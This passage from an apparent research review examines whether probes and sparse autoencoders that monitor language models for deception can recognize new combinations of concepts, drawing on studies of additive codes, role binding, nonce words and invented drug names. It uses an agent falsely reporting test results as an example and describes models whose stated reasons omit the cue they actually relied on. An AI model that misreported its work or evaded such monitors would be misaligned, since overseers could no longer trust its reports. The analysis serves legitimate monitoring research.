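The theorem depends heavily on stability. Without it, Uselis and colleagues could construct two-dimensional codes that are not additive, even though linear probes classify every combination correctly. They call stability an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice. A monitor doesn't need its probabilities to be identical after retraining, and in the table above, a probe still worked well in a new setting when $a$ was 0.8. The theorem describes the code that would guarantee transfer, and codes close to it may transfer fairly well.

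### How close image models come

Uselis and colleagues measured this in three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The test images varied systematically in properties such as shape, size and colour. The researchers estimated the vector for "square", for example, by averaging the activations of all images of squares. They then checked how well sums of such vectors reproduced the activations, considering only the directions that probes use.

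The sums accounted for 40–60% of the variation, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09–0.12, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. The average was 0.32 in an untrained network.

Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations in each collection and tested them on combinations left out of training. On all three collections, the probes were more accurate for models with more additive codes, meaning those where the sums explained a larger share of the variation. This is a correlation across models, so additive structure may accompany other things that make a model good.

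It is also unclear how far the measurements apply to deception in a language model. The theorem doesn't depend on the inputs being images, but it assumes a fixed network, linear probes and concepts that are either present or absent. Varying the parts of a deception one at a time is also much harder than showing the same square in every size and colour.

### Additive codes in a crowded space

A model with more features than dimensions can't make all of them orthogonal. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear probe may then be unable to read the model's code, even if the code is additive. In its example, there are a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. A method that searches for the few active concepts needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, needs about 20,000. A typical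 language model has around 4,000. These estimates are for recovering every concept, and a single important one could be easier to read if its direction were well separated from the rest.

In one toy case, three features share two dimensions, and two of them are active at a time. A probe for the first feature can fit the training combinations well by relying on whatever occurs alongside that feature, then fail when the first and third features appear together for the first time.

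In larger simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on held-out combinations. A method that first learned the features' directions and then solved for the active features in each activation reached 0.92. With 10,000 features, this method did worse than the linear probe, but when the true directions were supplied, accuracy was about 0.97 even at that scale. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recognize the new combinations, but using it required knowing the features' directions, which sparse autoencoders also try to learn.

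All these failures occurred in simulated data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their method on real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text, because they found no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

### When the answer is not a sum

Even with a perfect additive code, a detector may fail because of what it has to detect. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies kernel models, which respond to a new input according to its similarity to the training examples. A linear probe on fixed activations is one such model. The paper assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

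Under this assumption, a kernel model can only add up values, one for each component and one for each group of components that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. For an input with two components, the response to a training example is

$$f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

The last term lets the model memorize any training set. A pair that never occurred in training has no such term, so the response is $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$. With three components, the model can also use any pair in the new input that occurred in training.

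This is a serious restriction for detecting lies, because a false claim is a mismatch between what someone says and what is true. Suppose an activation contains only two separate parts, one representing an agent's claim that a test passed or failed and the other representing the actual result. A probe trains on an honest report of a pass, an honest report of a failure and a false report of a failure, and learns to score them 0, 0 and 1. An additive score for the remaining case, a false report of a pass, must then be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the probe would rate this lie as more honest than either honest report.

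The restriction applies to the detector, but not necessarily to the model it monitors. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave networks a task that also depends on matches between items, in which they had to infer whether A is equivalent to C from whether A is equivalent to B and B to C. Networks whose internal features stayed nearly fixed during training failed, as the theory predicts, while those that learned new features succeeded. A language model could likewise compare the claim with the result in an early layer and represent the mismatch as a separate feature. A linear probe on a later layer could then read that feature, as the worked example assumes when it uses the direction $u$.

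A kernel model can also go wrong on tasks that it could solve by adding. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each component has a hidden number and the right answer is the sum. If the representation contains features for whole pairs as well as for single components, the model uses the pair features to memorize part of the training data and learns the single components too weakly. By their formula, if pair features make up half of the representation, the answers for new pairs are 50% of the correct value when two items appear in training with every possible partner, and 83% when ten do. Image networks trained to add pairs of handwritten digits similarly underestimated the sums of new pairs.

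### Who deceives whom

A sum of features also has no order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is just the duck vector plus the capybara vector, it is the same when the capybara is perched on the duck. Similarly, "the assistant deceives the user" and "the user deceives the assistant" have the same parts, but an operator may want an alarm only for the first.

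Researchers have proposed several ways for a network to bind a part to its role. One is to transform each vector according to the role before adding:

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $x$ is the deceiver, $y$ is the deceived, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. If $v$ is the vector for the assistant, it becomes $Av$ when the assistant deceives and $Bv$ when it is deceived. For random matrices these two are nearly orthogonal, so a probe can tell the roles apart. But a probe that has met the assistant only as a victim may then fail to recognize it as a culprit.

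Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates of a feature "echo" vectors and describe how a probe might learn the wrong one. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's activation to the current word's. A toxicity probe trained only on the last word of each prompt, which is usually harmless, might learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". The probe could work well in testing and still miss the toxic word itself.

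Another proposal is to multiply the vectors. The outer product $xy^\top$ is a table of every number in $x$ times every number in $y$, and a network would have to compress this table to fit it into an activation. With 1,000 features there are a million possible pairs, each with its own direction. If the vectors for "refund" and "test log" are orthogonal, so are the products for "lie about a refund" and "lie about a test log". Such a code is fully productive, since a fixed rule computes each combination from its parts. Yet a linear probe trained on the first lie would give the second a score of 0, as if the model had stored the two combinations separately.

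Real networks may or may not multiply vectors this way. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative result for CLIP and some positive signs in recurrent networks, an older design.

A transformer can also spread a relation over several tokens. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the activations for "Ann" and "pie" might contain matching tags, or one might contain a pointer to the other's position. If the tags are arbitrary and differ from text to text, a probe trained on many texts would have no consistent direction to learn. A detector would have to compare the two activations to find out who loves what.

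There is good evidence that language models use mechanisms of this general kind. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters questions such as "Who loves pie?" They copied the last token's activation from one prompt into the model's run on a second prompt, which paired some of the same people and foods differently, and observed which answer the model gave.

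The models combined three ways of looking up the answer: by the position of the relevant clause, by the word in the question ("pie"), and through a direct pointer to the answer ("Ann"). In lists of 20 facts, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two methods. A simulation that combined all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

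These mechanisms may leave little trace in any single activation. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four older models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It compared sentences such as "the tiger punched the panther" with a passive version with the same meaning and an active version with the roles reversed. In all four models, activations were more similar when the grammar matched than when the meaning did, whereas people judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar.

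Denning and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from the activations whether two sentences had the same roles. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In BERT, the only model whose attention heads they tested, one head reached 79%. (Attention heads determine how much each word draws on the others.) The classifiers for activations read only one token per sentence, so they could have missed information held at the nouns. Similarly, a monitor limited to one token may detect that a text involves deception but not who is deceiving whom.

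## Experiments with invented words and invented drug names

A language model that writes "glitchiness" may have built the word or may have retrieved it from memory, because the word probably occurs in its training data. Linguists avoid this problem by using nonce words, which they invent for an experiment. The best known is "wug", from a test that Jean Berko Gleason devised for children in 1958. The child sees a picture of an imaginary creature and hears that it is a wug, then sees two of them and completes the sentence "Now there are two ...". A child who answers "wugs" has never heard that plural, so it can't come from memory.

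But only the whole word is new. The child already knows the ending -s and words like "bugs" and "mugs", so "wugs" might come from a general rule or from its resemblance to a few familiar words. The answer also shows only what the child can produce, not how the child represents it mentally. Both limits also apply to tests of language models.

### Plurals and long words

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports a wug test given to 160 people and six models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 30 invented nouns in each language. BERT, a model from 2018, failed almost completely. The other five (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) did about as well as people overall. Four of them formed every Spanish plural correctly, while people got 95.7% right. In English the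 five did better than people, who scored 84.8%.

The models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did, presumably because larger communities write more of the text that models learn from. But four languages are too few to separate the two explanations with much confidence.

High scores on this test are weak evidence that a model applies a rule, because the researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one. The English nouns included "rospital" and "bocket", and a model could write "rospitals" because it has learned "hospitals".

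Turkish and Finnish allow a harder test, because speakers build long words by adding endings in a fixed order. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a root and a shuffled list of endings and asked for the complete word. For example, the Turkish root "değer" (value) with -ip, -len and -dir makes "değerlendirip". In the other half of the test, the model learned that an invented root, "diser", means "değer", and had to produce "diserlendirip". The endings and their order are the same in both cases, which differ only in how familiar the root and the word are.

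The table shows the share of words that GPT-4, the best of the models, assembled correctly. Two native speakers of each language completed a sample of the same items. The last row for each language gives the score for putting the endings in a random order.

| | Real root | Invented root |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish: GPT-4 | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| Turkish: people | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Turkish: random order | 25.0% | 24.2% |
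| Finnish: GPT-4 | 44.2% | 34.4% |
| Finnish: people | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Finnish: random order | 29.8% | 30.2% |

GPT-4's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points when the root was invented, while people's dropped by about two. With invented Turkish roots, GPT-4's accuracy also fell as words got longer, from 72% for words with two endings to 10% for words with seven. People got 80% of the seven-ending words right, although they saw only ten of them.

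Some of GPT-4's apparent skill at combining Turkish endings was probably recall, because its errors were different when the roots were invented. With real roots, only 31% of its wrong answers were impossible words. Most of the rest were real Turkish words that ignored the instructions, often by including an ending that was not on the list. Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards frequent words. With invented roots, there was no familiar word to recall, and 79% of the wrong answers were impossible words. All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

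### Rules or analogy

When a model handles a new word correctly, it may be applying a general rule or following the most similar words it has stored. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-J, an open model from 2021, because its training text is public and they could check which words appeared in it.

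They invented 200 adjectives, 50 each ending in -able, -ish, -ive and -ous, and measured whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun ending in -ity or the one ending in -ness. They then fitted two much simpler models to the real adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. The first infers rules, such as "use -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word. The second stores every example and chooses the ending whose stored examples most resemble the new word. Each model had two versions, one that counts every distinct word once and one that counts every occurrence.

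Regular adjectives can't distinguish the two explanations. English has over a thousand nouns like "selfishness" and none in -ishity, so both simple models turn "friquish" into "friquishness", and so does GPT-J. The test therefore depends on adjectives in -ive and -ous, which can take either -ness or -ity. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicts -ity, and most nouns formed from adjectives in -lative also end in -ity (88, against 27 in -ness). But one of the closest neighbours of "pepulative" is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogy model that counts occurrences therefore predicts "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does.

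For all the invented adjectives in -ous, this analogy model agreed with GPT-J 70.3% of the time, and the better rule model 65.7%. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results slightly favour analogy.

Hofmann and colleagues found stronger evidence in real words. For adjectives with only one corresponding noun in the training text, they measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing alternative. The preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for those that occur at most ten times, even when the adjective had a completely regular ending such as -ish or -less. A rule that builds every such noun afresh would not produce this difference. They conclude that GPT-J stores regular nouns too, and that no part of its behaviour here comes from rules.

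The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the evidence. A network could store "selfishness" and also be able to compute it from its parts. The frequency effect would then come from the stored copy, and would not show that the network can't compute the word.

People also seem to form these nouns by analogy, but unlike the language models, they seem to count each distinct word once, however often it occurs. Twenty-two native speakers chose between -ity and -ness for the same invented adjectives. For adjectives ending in -ive, the analogy model that counts this way matched the majority's choice 76% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-J and 44% for GPT-4. For -ous, the figures were 64%, 50% and 40%. GPT-4, though newer and much larger than GPT-J, scored below the 50% expected by chance for both endings.

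This finding bears on the linguists' prediction that variety makes a pattern productive. If a language model generalizes from the number of occurrences rather than the number of distinct words, one trick repeated ten thousand times in training could have more influence on how it handles a new situation than a hundred different tricks that each appeared once. However, GPT-J and GPT-4 are old models, and results about noun endings may not apply to deception.

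### Recognizing a category without using it

Experiments with newer models show that a model can recognize what kind of thing an invented word names and still fail to treat it accordingly. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4-Flash and several smaller models. In one experiment, four sentences introduced an invented noun as a container (for example, Jim rinses the glempkit and corks it), and in a fifth, Jim sipped the glempkit. English speakers accept this easily because the name of a container can stand for its contents. They find the reverse less natural, as when someone chips a substance called "tropmir". GPT-5.4 preferred the more natural version in 75% of the pairs and Qwen3-32B in 85%, compared with 94% for two human annotators. Three smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 49% and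 65%.

The models could therefore infer a new noun's category from context and, if they were large enough, combine it sensibly with a verb. They were much worse at avoiding combinations that English speakers avoid. Speakers say "the cat that was asleep" and "the sleeping cat", but not usually "the asleep cat". The same restriction applies to "afraid", "awake" and other adjectives of this type. In an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people extended it to invented adjectives such as "asneld". The table shows how often people and GPT-5.4 put each type of adjective before the noun.

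| | "Asleep" type | Other adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People, real words | 20% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, real words | 22.5% | 95% |
| People, invented words | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, invented words | 75% | 65% |

When choosing a sentence, GPT-5.4 followed the restriction closely for real words and not at all for invented ones. Yet when the researchers asked directly which invented adjectives were like "asleep", the models sorted them almost perfectly.

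A restriction tied to meaning carried over to invented verbs somewhat better. People say "sold her sister the document" but not "transported her sister the document". With invented verbs, GPT-5.4 chose this word order for 32.5% of the verbs of giving and 20% of the verbs of transport, compared with 37.5% and 15% for real verbs. This result is the more relevant one because deception is also a category of meaning. However, most of the other models showed little or no difference between the two kinds of invented verbs.

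Small networks that learn only verb forms have a similar weakness. In Spanish, "pongo" (I put) shares its stem with subjunctive forms such as "ponga", but not with "pones" (you put). Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five designs of small transformer on such verbs. The best three learned which forms go together. Given invented verbs, they used the special stem throughout the subjunctive but didn't extend it to the "I" form, where people used it most readily. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared five language models with people and found that the models were much less sensitive than people to patterns inside invented words.

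All these experiments measure behaviour. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) also changes the model's internal representation of a word. It studies the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. A model receives an ordinary nonce word as a series of familiar tokens, so the experimenters instead used a reserved token, which is in the model's vocabulary but never occurs in its training data. They gave this token a vector similar to those of real words, then varied only its component along the direction for a word's initial sound. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", with the reserved token as the noun. Changing that component shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all three models tested, on average over 500 invented vectors.

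A known direction had its usual effect on a word the model had never encountered, as it should in a productive code. However, the feature is very simple, and the experimenters put it into the vector themselves, so the result doesn't show that a model would assign the right features to a new concept on its own.

### Invented drug names

Drug names are useful for a larger test because their endings are designed to carry meaning. The World Health Organization standardizes many of these endings. For example, -cillin indicates an antibiotic related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 653 real drugs from a list of such endings and invented two names to match each one. For "ampicillin", they combined an invented stem with the real ending to make "dimicillin", and with an invented ending to make "dimiglimto". They searched the web to check that no drugs with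 the invented names exist.

The study tested ten models on two tasks. The models included Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and several small open models, three of them specialized in medicine. In the multiple-choice task, the question "What is dimicillin?" had four possible answers: the definition that fits the name's ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, the model had to say whether the drug was effective for a given condition, and another model judged whether the answer treated the drug as real.

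Models were more likely to choose the corresponding definition, or to discuss the drug as a real one, when an invented name had a real ending than when it was wholly invented. In the multiple-choice task, this effect was stronger in larger models. Meditron3, a small medical model, accepted almost any name as a medicine in the open-ended task, including names with no real part. Some models even described "tablecillin" as a plausible drug, although the name begins with an everyday word. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models more cautious, but it also made them reject a few more real drugs.

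The first safety lesson from these results is that a model can treat something it has never encountered as a member of a known class because it recognizes one part of it. A monitor for new kinds of deception needs this ability, but here it caused errors, because "dimicillin" belongs to no class of drugs. Of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 79% contained information that annotators could trace to real drugs, and most of those also contained information that they couldn't trace to any.

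### Separating the ending, the stem and the whole name

Tests with invented names show what effect an ending can have by itself, but not whether a model relies on the ending when it answers a question about a real drug. To find out, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the ending or both, and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities. In the labels, R means real and N means nonce, and the stem comes first.

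| Label | Name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| RR | ampicillin | 0.9 |
| NR | dimicillin | 0.7 |
| RN | ampiglimto | 0.2 |
| NN | dimiglimto | 0.1 |

The real name raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.8. Three scores divide up this effect:

$$\text{affix} = \frac{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}, \qquad \text{stem} = \frac{p_{RN} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}},$$

$$\text{holistic} = \frac{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}}.$$

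The affix score is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75, so the ending alone produces three quarters of the effect. The stem score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125.

The numerator of the holistic score is the interaction, which is what the combination contributes beyond the separate effects of its parts. The ending adds 0.6 to the baseline of 0.1 and the stem adds 0.1, so "ampicillin" would reach 0.8 if the effects only added up. It reaches 0.9, so the interaction is 0.1 and the holistic score is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The three scores always sum to 1.

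If "dimicillin" had scored only 0.15, the affix score would be 0.06 and the holistic score 0.81. The model would then recognize the drug only by its full name, much as English speakers retrieve "warmth" as a whole word. Researchers can use the same arithmetic for any two parts they can replace independently, including the parts of a harmful request.

The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so Mo and colleagues calculated the scores for three open models with 7 billion parameters each. They used ten sets of invented names for each drug and averaged the results. If the total effect was not reliably above 0.1, they classed the drug as having no signal. Otherwise they classed it by its highest score, if that score exceeded the second-highest by at least 0.1. The table gives the number of drugs in each class, with the multiple-choice task first and the open-ended task second.

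| Class | OLMo 3 | Qwen2.5 | Meditron3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affix-dependent | 120 / 80 | 206 / 110 | 204 / 39 |
| Holistic | 115 / 172 | 157 / 187 | 152 / 97 |
| Stem-dependent | 11 / 34 | 9 / 60 | 9 / 23 |
| Mixed | 23 / 33 | 31 / 38 | 46 / 20 |
| No signal | 384 / 334 | 250 / 258 | 242 / 474 |

In the multiple-choice task, OLMo showed no reliable signal for 384 of the 653 drugs. It responded to these real names much as it did to nonsense, so we can't use them to tell whether it combines the parts of a name or stores the name whole. The remaining 269 included similar numbers of affix-dependent and holistic drugs.

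How much the models relied on the ending of a drug's name depended on the task. The ending was often enough for a model to pick the right definition. When the model had to judge whether a drug suited a particular condition, far fewer drugs were affix-dependent, and more were holistic in OLMo and Qwen. The scores therefore describe how a model answers a particular question about a drug, and the same drug can fall into different classes in different tasks. A concept of deception might likewise appear productive in one test and stored in another.

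A model that relies on a drug name's ending can confuse one real drug with another. In the open-ended task, antazoline had an affix score of 2.27 and a holistic score of −1.52 in OLMo. An affix score above 1 means that invented names with the same ending tended to score higher than the real drug. OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. It correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which had high holistic scores.

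### When a sum looks like an interaction

A high holistic score doesn't prove that a model has a separate representation of the whole name. The scores are calculated from output probabilities, and converting a model's internal totals into probabilities can create an interaction where there was none.

Suppose a model decides whether a drug is real by adding up evidence. It starts at −4, adds 3 for a real stem and 3 for a real ending, and converts the total $x$ into a probability of answering "yes" with the standard formula

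$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

A wholly invented name has a total of −4 and a probability of 0.02. With one real part, the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27. With two real parts, the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The affix and stem scores are both 0.29 and the holistic score is 0.42, so the drug would count as holistic even though the model only added the contributions of the two parts.

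The distortion can also go the other way. If the total starts at −2 and each real part adds 4, one real part brings the probability to 0.88. The second can raise it only to just under 1, so the holistic score is −0.73. Calculating the interaction from the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, would correctly give zero in both examples, because the log-odds equal the original totals.

Some drugs in the holistic class may therefore have an additive code. This objection applies less to the affix-dependent class, since the main requirement there is that an invented name with the right ending scores nearly as high as the real one.

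### Frequent names, early layers and the order of learning

OLMo's training data is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug name occurs in it and test the prediction that models tend to store frequent combinations as wholes. In the multiple-choice task, more frequent drugs had higher holistic scores (a rank correlation of 0.17) and lower affix scores (−0.21). Both correlations remained after the researchers controlled for how well the model recognized each drug overall. In the open-ended task, frequency had a similar correlation with the holistic score (0.19) but no significant correlation with the affix score. The significant correlations fit the prediction but are weak, and frequency leaves most of the differences between drugs unexplained.

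The researchers used activation patching to find where in the network the ending has its effect. They ran OLMo on a name such as "dimicillin" and on a wholly invented one such as "dimiglimto", then copied single activations from the first run into the second. If the model then gave the answer that fits -cillin, the copied activation must have carried information about the ending.

Copying activations at the last token of the drug name had the largest early effects, roughly between layers 2 and 10 of OLMo's 32. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Copying activations from names with only a real stem had much less effect. Names like "dimicillin" had almost as much effect as the real drug names for affix-dependent drugs, but less for holistic drugs. Qwen showed the same pattern.

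Mo and colleagues also searched for a single direction that controls the answer. Moving OLMo's activations along it at layer 8 switched the answer to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the cases where the model had strongly favoured the drug class. Moving them the opposite way switched the answer to the drug class in 76% of the cases where the model had strongly favoured "non-existent drug". A random direction had almost no effect. The researchers trained the direction on pairs of names with the same ending and opposite answers, so it seems to control whether the model relies on a familiar ending rather than what any particular ending means.

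A probe on this part of the network could therefore detect a familiar component in a new name. But a probe on another token or in a much later layer might miss it, even though the information still affects the answer.

The researchers also tested copies of OLMo saved earlier in its training, using 50 drugs that the finished model recognized by their endings and 50 that it recognized only by their full names. The model learned to link the first group to their drug classes before the second. One likely reason is that an ending occurs in many drug names, so the model encounters it more often in training than most single names.

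However, drug endings are an unusually favourable case for combination, because people designed them to be consistent, they appear in the same place in every name, and each indicates one drug class. The parts of a deception may not be as orderly. The patching experiments also covered only small models and drugs whose four versions had the same number of tokens, which left 168 cases.

### What models give as their reasons

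The second lesson for safety is that models often don't mention the ending when they explain an answer that depends on it. Mo and colleagues took 70 affix-dependent drugs and 70 invented names with the same endings, and asked OLMo, Qwen and Meditron3 to choose a definition and explain the choice. For the real drugs, the models chose the definition that fits the ending 172 times but mentioned the ending in only 7 of the explanations. This isn't conclusive, since a model may also have relied on information about the drug itself.

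With invented names, the ending is the only useful information. The models chose the matching definition 109 times and gave the ending as a reason in 22 of those cases. OLMo did so in 12 of 26 cases, Qwen in 8 of 41 and Meditron3 in 2 of 42.

In a separate check on open-ended answers from Gemini-3-Flash, Meditron3 and OLMo, between 66% and 98% of the answers that accepted an invented name as a real drug expressed no uncertainty about it. A person or monitor reading only these answers would often have no sign that the model was guessing from a few letters. Mo and colleagues detected the guessing by changing the name and observing how the answer changed.

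## Searching the network for stored units

Changing a drug's name shows how much a model's answer depends on the whole name, but it doesn't show what the network contains. If a model stores "warmth" as a whole, researchers should be able to find something inside the network that corresponds to the word and can't be explained by the word's pieces.

### Whole words from meaningless pieces

Language models constantly have to recognize whole words, because tokenizers often split words at points unrelated to meaning. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these means north or east, so the model has to look up the word or work it out somewhere in its layers.

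In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from a single activation. At the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the last token itself. Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name, and that these wholes form an implicit vocabulary.

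They then tried to list this vocabulary by searching texts for sequences of tokens that showed the drop. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 such sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. But the search found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names. The drop occurs on average, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model has stored a particular word.

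In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether one activation is enough to identify a word. They took the activation at a word's last token, put it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether the model wrote out all the tokens of the original. With activations from the best layers (5 to 7), Llama-2-7B succeeded for 64% of multi-token words. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked. These words may be missing from what Kaplan and colleagues call the model's inner lexicon, or the method may have failed to recover them.

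Kaplan and colleagues also found signs that the model retrieves words from its weights. For 85% of the words they examined, one of the network's feedforward blocks added a vector associated with the full word to the last token's activation. This happened before the layer where the word could first be read from the activation itself. A simple classifier could distinguish real words from shuffled tokens with 89% accuracy at the last token, but only 61% at the token before it.

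The two studies seem to conflict because one finds that a word's pieces disappear from the last token's activation, while the other finds that the same model can write the pieces out again from such an activation. The findings can both be true if the activation identifies the word in a form that the model's later layers can turn back into those pieces but a linear probe for single tokens can't decode.

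Neither study shows that the model stores a word's meaning as a unit, because the pieces of a word's spelling are not parts of its meaning. Once the model has recognized "northeastern", it might still represent the word by combining a feature for north with one for east. Feucht and colleagues also tested only names the model had learned. If the last token of an invented town's name showed the same drop, the drop would suggest that the model groups tokens rather than retrieving something from memory.

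These are early results on models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The 2026 study of "pick up" and similar phrases addressed the question more directly, since "up" has a meaning of its own. In the text models, the effect of a phrase's frequency on "up" grew stronger in later layers, which looks more like gradual drift than a single retrieval. Houghton and colleagues also found the effect in the part of the speech recognition model Whisper that writes the transcript.

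### How a dictionary can merge two features

Researchers who don't know in advance which concepts to look for often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction $d_i$. For an activation $x$, the autoencoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every latent, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

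$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where the first term is the error and $S$ is a penalty that grows with the number or the strength of the active latents. (Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.) Researchers then work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

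A latent that is active only on invented test logs would not by itself show that the model has stored the trick of inventing them as a unit. The latent belongs to the autoencoder, and the sparsity penalty can lead the autoencoder to merge features that the model keeps separate.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose the model's code is perfectly additive, with (1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for square and (1, 1) for a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for blue and one for square can rebuild the blue square exactly, using two latents with a strength of 1 each. A dictionary with a "blue square" latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can also do this, using one latent with a strength of 1.41. The merged latent gives a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents (1 against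 2) or adds up their strengths (1.41 against 2).

A dictionary needs six latents to represent three colours and three shapes separately, and nine to represent each combination with a merged latent. A large dictionary has room for all nine, so it can end up with a latent for every coloured shape even though the model represents each one as the sum of a colour and a shape.

A larger dictionary can also divide a broad latent into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one case, a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text. So the units a researcher finds depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

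### Taking latents apart

To compare dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. They then used a method they call stitching, which copies latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A copied latent that reduced the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error carried information the smaller dictionary already covered, so the reconstruction included it twice.

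Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Failing to find a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has no unit for it. Other latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

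Leask and colleagues tested this directly by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with E. The parts of the latent for rugby included sports, Ireland and words beginning with R. When a language model saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents that smaller autoencoders had learned directly from the activations.

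So a latent that looks like a stored unit may be a sum of more general features. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Meta-latents for scientist, German and famous would fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, so something else must distinguish the two. The remaining 45% could include a component specific to Einstein, or it could be error from describing 49,152 directions with so few meta-latents. The second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its meta-latents may not be the model's own units either.

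Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the same idea to discourage merging. The two autoencoders train together, and the first pays a penalty for every latent that the second can easily rebuild. The penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = e^{-\epsilon_i^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error in rebuilding the latent's direction and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty falls. A latent that is an exact sum of a few shared parts has a penalty of 1, and one that the shared parts can't approximate has a penalty near 0.

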